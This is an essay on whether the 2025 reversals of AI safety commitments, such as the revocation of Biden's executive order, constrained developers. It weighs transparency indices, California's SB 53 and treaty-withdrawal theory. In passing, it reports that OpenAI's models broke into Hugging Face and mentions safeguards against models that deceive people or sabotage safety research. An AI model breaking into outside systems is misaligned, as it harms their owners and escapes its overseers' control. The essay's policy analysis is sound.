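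The transparency index's average score rose in 2024 and fell back in 2025. The fall is weak evidence that the revocation mattered, because the researchers had rewritten most of the test. They kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. In 2024, companies could also earn points by disclosing new information in reports to the researchers, which raised that year's average. The clearest sign of a decline is that only seven companies submitted such reports in 2025, down from fourteen in 2024, a count that doesn't depend on the scoring.

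Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had evaluated their main model's risks before release and reported the results when it came out. Google, Meta and xAI were not among them.

Meta failed the first AI Safety Index in 2024 and Anthropic got the best grade, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. By winter 2025 the index covered eight companies, and all of them got Ds or Fs for their plans to control extremely powerful AI (Fortune, 2025). Between then and summer 2026, Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+, while the grades of OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek fell. The grades of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud did not change.

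Biden's order had never restrained Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) or DeepSeek, both Chinese companies, so its revocation can hardly explain why their grades fell. The institute had also added indicators on military use and companies' responses to serious incidents, which may have lowered some grades even if the conduct it measured before hadn't changed.

### Why the comparison is weak

Even perfect scores for every year would not isolate the effect of the reversals, because too much else changed at the same time.

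Competition increased, most visibly after DeepSeek released R1. That gave companies a reason to shorten their tests, whatever the government's policy was. Models also became more dangerous, which was a reason for more caution. Anthropic held back Mythos, for example, but had no comparable model in 2024.

European law pushed companies to disclose more. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice that requires a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. An American company that kept its framework after January 2025 may therefore have done so to prepare for the EU rules.

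Finally, developers may have been acting in their own interest throughout. Testing helps them find faults, reassures business customers and gives them some defence in court. If self-interest was their main motive, they would have behaved much the same without Biden's order.

A better study would compare companies that had to report to Commerce with similar companies that did not. If both groups faced the same competition and the same progress in AI, the difference between their changes would be an estimate of the effect of removing the duty:

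effect = (covered companies after − covered companies before) − (other companies after − other companies before)

The published scores are too poor for this, as a rough attempt shows. Between 2024 and 2025 the transparency scores of five large American developers fell by 2 points (Amazon), 5 (Anthropic), 6 (Google), 14 (OpenAI) and 29 (Meta), or 11.2 on average. Mistral, a French company that very probably had no duty to report, fell by 37:

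−11.2 − (−37) = +25.8

The comparison is not credible evidence that losing the duty made the American companies almost 26 points more transparent than they would otherwise have been. Mistral can't represent every company outside the order, the indicators had changed, and the index measures what companies tell the public, while the duty concerned confidential filings.

A useful comparison would need the list of companies that received the Commerce survey in January 2024, and enough companies just above and below the thresholds. It would also need an outcome that the duty could plausibly affect, such as whether a company tested a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. Internal records would be better evidence than this comparison or any index if they showed, for example, that a company had planned a test in December 2024 and cancelled it in February 2025, with an email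 giving the revocation as the reason.

Outsiders can't do this work without help from Commerce, which has the list, and the companies, which have the records. Wang and colleagues suggest an easier remedy for future commitments: companies would report, some months after making one, what they changed because of it. Companies would be tempted to exaggerate, but outsiders could at least check specific claims.

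### The state laws

The system of voluntary safety pledges has begun to erode before governments have created a lasting alternative, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). State laws are the main replacements so far in the United States.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2026). Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they normally have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident. According to Stelling and colleagues,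 the framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

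Illinois's 2026 law, SB 315, adds audits, which would address a weakness in the companies' own policies. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had no provision for internal audit. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether the procedures worked. The White House accord's promise of external auditors isn't binding.

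California's SB 53 replaces only part of the reporting duty that Trump ended. Developers don't have to send the state regular reports on their planned training runs and computing clusters, the information that would have given Commerce early warning. But the public can read much of the documentation they produce under the law. A three-week delay in publishing a model card, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably be illegal under SB 53.

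A dispute over OpenAI soon showed that the law may be hard to enforce. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cyber capability without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. This was a cautious classification, and OpenAI's own framework called for extra safeguards on models classified as "High".

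According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without protections against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that its framework required those protections only when a model had both high cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

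A company that writes its own rules has an incentive to keep them vague, and SB 53 may strengthen that incentive by fining companies that break them. A $1 million fine is also small for these companies, at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Still, the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether OpenAI had broken the law, whereas a year earlier Google's critics could accuse it only of breaking a promise.

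The federal withdrawal probably helped these laws pass, but the movement behind them began earlier. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, while Biden's order was in force and Commerce was preparing its reporting rule. Newsom vetoed it that September. SB 53 was a response to that veto, and California might well have passed it even if Harris had won the presidency.

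The case for federal influence is stronger in New York, where Hochul complained when she signed the RAISE Act that the federal government was lagging behind. A working federal scheme would have made that argument harder to use and given companies a better case against separate state rules. Illinois acted more than a year after the revocation, but the timing alone is weak evidence of why it acted.

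The companies' attitude to these laws has also shifted. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then said in August 2026 that the law should go further. An expert quoted in Fortune thought tougher rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The change also came a month after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face, when the company clearly needed to reassure regulators and investors.

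## Does a cheap exit show that a commitment restrained little?

An easy exit is weak evidence that a commitment restrained little. When a government can leave easily, its departure shows that it thought the commitment's burden outweighed its benefit, but not how heavy the burden was. The United States, for example, has left treaties that placed real limits on its missiles and missile defences by giving six months' notice. For the AI safety commitments dropped in 2025, what each text required is better evidence of restraint than how easily the two governments dropped it.

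### The case for the inference

The argument starts from research on treaties. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had found that governments generally keep their international agreements, although they are rarely punished for breaking them. The scholars concluded that enforcement matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that this finding proved much less than it seemed to, because governments choose which treaties to make, and most treaties require "only modest departures" from what governments would have done anyway.

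They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. A listener can learn little about the orchestra by counting mistakes without knowing how hard the pieces are. For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is depth, which they defined as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what those states would have done without it. Depth is close to restraint, but it measures the change a text requires rather than what anyone actually did differently.

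By this standard, some famous agreements were shallow. In the first SALT agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their land-based missile launchers at what they already had or were building. SALT II let their nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts came before they ratified it.

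Downs and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by abandoning the treaty for a time. The more the treaty requires, the more a country gains by cheating, so the punishment has to be heavier. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5 per cent holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

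They wrote about keeping promises, but their reasoning also applies to leaving them. If a government faces no penalty for leaving, it probably promised only what it was happy to do. And if the promise had changed much, somebody would have lost by its removal and fought to keep it, so an easy exit suggests that nobody had much to lose.

Research on treaties gives this extension some support. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) found that when a state leaves a treaty, the damage to later cooperation spreads further into other policy areas if the withdrawal has greater material consequences.

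An easy exit can also weaken a commitment before anyone leaves. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) points out that states have less reason to invest in complying with an agreement if they fear their partners will soon quit. The same could happen with domestic rules. A company that expected Donald Trump to win in November 2024 had little reason to prepare for the quarterly reports that the Commerce Department had proposed that September.

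But the tariff model also gives a reason to doubt the inference. If deeper promises are more tempting to break, a government that faces no penalty should abandon those first. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever and the one with the most violations. One Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. A government may therefore break or drop a promise because the promise required too much.

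The argument is also strongest when the same government makes a promise and later decides whether to keep it. President Biden chose the terms of Executive Order 14110 and kept to them, whereas Trump revoked an order that had not been written to suit him. His revocation is evidence of his own preferences, but much weaker evidence of whether Biden had asked agencies and developers for anything difficult.

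### A model of the decision to leave

Let *c* be the burden a government sees in a commitment, *b* the benefit it sees, and *x* the exit cost. The government leaves when:

*c* − *b* > *x*

All three are the government's own valuations, so *c* can include ideological dislike as well as money and staff time. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | *c* | *b* | *x* | *c* − *b* | Decision |
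|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light burden, free exit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Leave |
| Heavy burden, free exit | 300 | 2 | 0 | 298 | Leave |
| No burden, political gain from leaving | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Leave |
| Heavy burden, expensive exit | 300 | 2 | 100 | 298 | Leave |
| Heavy burden, prohibitive exit | 300 | 2 | 400 | 298 | Stay |

Leaving a commitment without penalty is not evidence that its burden was light. Someone who knows only that a government left without penalty can't tell whether the burden was 3, 300 or nothing. If the penalty *x* is zero, leaving shows that the burden *c* was greater than the benefit *b*, but it sets no upper limit on *c*. A large penalty can be evidence of a heavy burden, because a government that gives up a benefit of 2 and accepts a penalty of 100 to leave must have judged the burden to be more than 102.

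A negative *b* means that keeping the commitment hurts a leader politically. In *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, Arias argues that announcing a withdrawal works mainly as a cue for the leader's supporters. She is writing about international agreements, but revoking a domestic order that a party has promised to repeal probably works in much the same way. Trump therefore had a reason to revoke Biden's order even if it burdened nobody.

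The model also gives reason to doubt that the commitments governments keep are restraining them. If ministers could close the British testing institute with little penalty and still choose to fund it, they presumably want it for its own sake, not because of the 2023 promise. This is close to the easy compliance that Downs and colleagues distrusted. A treaty can be different, because a state may accept a real burden only as long as other states do the same.

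There is a further difficulty with using the model for AI rules. The government decided whether to keep Biden's reporting duty, but developers had to do the reporting. The burden the government saw can be split into two parts:

*c* = *g* + *w* × *d*

Here *g* is the burden on the government, *d* is the burden on developers, and *w* is the weight the government gives to developers' interests. Depending on that weight, a government may keep a rule that burdens developers heavily or drop one that barely affects them. Trump did listen to technology executives, at least in 2026, when he shortened the proposed review of new models after they objected. His decisions may therefore reflect developers' burdens more than Biden's did, but we still can't calculate *d* from how easily a government dropped a commitment.

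The Commerce Department's low estimate of the hours the reporting duty would take is direct evidence on *d*, but even that estimate measures the burden of reporting rather than how much the duty restrained companies. A company can spend hundreds of hours on forms without changing its models, or cancel a dangerous project to avoid describing it to an official.

Companies' lobbying against a rule is usually a better sign of how much it burdens them than a government's decision to drop the rule, because the companies bear the burden and pay for the lobbying. In 2025, Microsoft and Meta made the proposed ban on state AI laws a top priority, so they evidently expected those laws to burden them.

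The model fits better when the same party bears the burden of a commitment and decides whether to leave it. Anthropic had voluntarily pledged to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough, and it dropped that pledge in 2026. Doing so risked its reputation for caution, so it probably expected the pledge to become a real constraint.

### How much a cheap exit should change an estimate

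Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a cheap exit is worth as evidence. The numbers here are again invented. Suppose an observer thinks a commitment is equally likely to be shallow or deep, and that a shallow one has a 95 per cent chance of being cheap to drop. Let *q* be the chance that a deep commitment of the same legal form is cheap to drop. After seeing a cheap exit, the observer should put the probability that the commitment was shallow at:

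(0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + *q* × 0.5)

If *q* is 80 per cent, the result is 0.475 ÷ 0.875, or 54 per cent, and the observer has learned almost nothing. If *q* is 20 per cent, the result is 0.475 ÷ 0.575, or 83 per cent, a substantial change. So the inference depends on how hard it normally is to drop deep commitments of that kind.

For executive orders, *q* is probably high, because a president can revoke a demanding order as easily as an empty one, with a signature and no vote. Powerful defenders could lower *q* if demanding orders tended to attract them, but the people a safety rule is meant to protect are usually numerous and unorganised, while the few companies it restricts have lobbyists. For statutes, *q* should be lower, because a law's defenders can resist its repeal in the legislature.

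What the observer believed at the start can matter more than the exit. Someone who had read Biden's order and seen that it gave officials no power to block a release might already have put the probability that it was shallow for developers at 80 per cent. With *q* at 80 per cent, the calculation becomes:

(0.95 × 0.8) ÷ (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.76 ÷ 0.92 = 83 per cent

This observer ends up 83 per cent confident, the same as the one who started at 50 per cent and thought deep commitments were hard to drop. But 80 of those points come from reading the order, and Trump's revocation added only three.

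Treaty practice suggests that *q* is high for many international commitments too. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. Most of the exit clauses he reviewed don't require a state to give reasons, and a typical notice of withdrawal is a letter of two or three paragraphs. If a state can leave most treaties with a short letter, whatever the treaties require of it, how easy it is to leave can't show which of them were shallow.

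Easy exits may even make governments readier to accept demanding agreements. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because it lets a government leave if an agreement turns out badly. He also warns that governments may leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, so negotiators have to make leaving neither too easy nor too hard. An easy exit on its own could therefore be a sign of either an ambitious agreement or an empty one.

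The same is true of informal agreements, which governments often prefer because they are quick, need no ratification and are easy to change or abandon. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with an informal agreement, under which the Soviet Union took its nuclear missiles out of Cuba. The Bletchley Declaration was also informal, but its signatories promised far less, so the legal form of an agreement doesn't show how much governments agreed to do.

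### Three treaty withdrawals

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States was withdrawing, and the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, reported little protest that day. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives had sued to stop Bush, but the treaty ended while their case was pending. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, another arms treaty, but START II had never entered into force.

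The treaty had evidently restrained some missile defence work. Two days after the withdrawal, officials broke ground for missile silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. A missile defence spokesman told VOA that this work had to wait until the treaty no longer applied. The Pentagon also planned to test a ship's radar on long-range targets that August, and listed the test among the benefits of leaving.

How much the ABM Treaty restrained the United States is less clear. Boese notes that the treaty would have allowed the Fort Greely site if it had been only for testing. The Pentagon called it a test site but said it could use the interceptors in an emergency. In December 2002 Bush announced that the United States would deploy ten interceptors in 2004, a small number for a national defence. The Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty* called the measurable results of withdrawal "modest".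 Immature technology was probably limiting American missile defence as much as the treaty was.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a clearer counterexample. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles to comply, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, as NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* explains, and it did not need the agreement of a court or any other body.

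After accusing Russia of violations for years, the United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. On 18 August it launched a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island in California that flew more than 500 kilometres (Dahlgren, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*, 2019). The Pentagon had said in March that it would carry out such a test once the treaty was no longer in force (DW, *US tests first cruise missile after treaty pullout*, 2019). That timing is hard to explain unless the treaty had been preventing the test.

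Long before the withdrawal, Downs and colleagues counted the INF Treaty among the deeper arms agreements, but they noted that the Soviet system collapsed soon after the treaty, so many of the missiles might have been eliminated without it. That doubt applies much more to the destruction of the missiles than to the American test in 2019. How easily the US left in 2019 also doesn't show how much the treaty had changed three decades earlier.

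Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol is a more complicated case. Canada had committed to cutting its greenhouse gas emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012, according to the Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011). It gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011. According to a United Nations notice (2011), the withdrawal would take effect exactly a year later, 16 days before the target period ended.

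The environment minister, Peter Kent, said Canada could have met the target only by drastic means, such as taking every vehicle off its roads. He claimed that missing it would have cost $14 billion, in a statement published in *Canada out of Kyoto* in Maclean's. Kent was defending his decision and had reason to choose alarming comparisons. But Canada was far from its target, and reaching it in time would have taken a large policy change.

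Kent also said that leaving formalised what his government had said since 2006, "that we will not implement the Kyoto Protocol". Maclean's added that the previous government had not met its targets either. Canada had promised a lot under Kyoto, even though it left easily, but the promise probably restrained it very little. The evidence for this is the years in which two governments did not carry out the promise, rather than the easy exit.

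All of these exits had some drawbacks, and some consequences of leaving a treaty appear only later. DW reported that the collapse of the INF Treaty had undermined confidence in arms control generally. Helfer describes several communist states that left UN agencies in the 1950s, returned within a few years and in some cases paid part of the fees for the time they had been away. Someone who judges an exit soon after it happens may therefore underestimate its consequences.

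### The opposite inference

People who think Biden's order mattered could reply that nobody would bother to revoke an order that had no effect. They could add that Trump also ordered a review of what agencies had done under it.

The revocation itself can't support this conclusion because it took too little effort. A president who can revoke an order with one line in a list of 78 may do so for symbolic reasons, or because the other party's president signed it.

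The review is better evidence, because it took officials' time and they probably would not have started it if they had expected to find no obstacles. But their decision to start it doesn't show that they found any.

What a government does after leaving a commitment is better evidence of how much the commitment restrained it than the fact that it left. Trump's budget office, for example, could have abolished the rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, but it kept much of their structure and dropped the separate safeguards on equity and discrimination. The parts it kept would probably have restrained Trump's government very little, because it chose much the same rules for itself, while the safeguards it dropped would have restrained it more.

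This is close to how Downs and colleagues measure depth, but Trump's choices show only what his own government preferred. To measure how much the order restrained Biden's agencies in 2024, we would need to know what they would have done if Biden had never signed it.

### The four steps of 2025

The revocation of **Executive Order 14110** is the only one of the four steps in which a government clearly withdrew from an entire commitment. It is strong evidence about the order's durability, because the order lasted just under 15 months and ended on the first day in office of a president who opposed it.

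The ease of reversing the order is weak evidence of how much it restrained anyone. Its text and results are more useful, and they show that it restrained federal agencies but give little sign that it restrained developers, who only had to report. This would still be true if Congress had needed eight months and a bitter fight to repeal the same provisions.

When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute, they kept their commitment to test frontier models, so for most of the institute's work there was no exit to draw conclusions from. They did drop bias from its remit, which was easy, but that ease doesn't show whether the institute's earlier work on bias had influenced any developer. To find out, a researcher would have to look at what the institute had tested and whether companies changed their models in response.

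The UK institute has kept testing models under two prime ministers, despite its change of name. Its lack of power over developers is a much better reason than the renaming to doubt that it restrained them.

The US institute's non-binding testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI have outlasted its change of name, presumably because both sides gain from them. Agreements that last for that reason may not restrain the companies much, since a developer that comes to see testing as a serious obstacle can stop.

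White House officials later halted the institute's public assessments with just an instruction. The change was easy to make but mattered a good deal, because the assessments had given the institute much of its influence over developers. The Commerce Department had given up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule almost as easily.

The US and the UK never joined the Paris declaration, so the exit model doesn't apply to their refusal to sign it. The refusal shows only that each government saw more burden than benefit in signing, and the burden may have been political, since the text required so little. It provides no evidence about how much the earlier declarations had restrained them.

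The model is also hard to apply to the Bletchley and Seoul texts. A state normally has to give formal notice to leave a treaty, so the date of its departure is known. The US may already have stopped acting on parts of Bletchley, but there is no departure date and no exit cost to measure. The Bletchley Declaration could outlast every other commitment of the period because it requires so little that no government has much reason to leave it.
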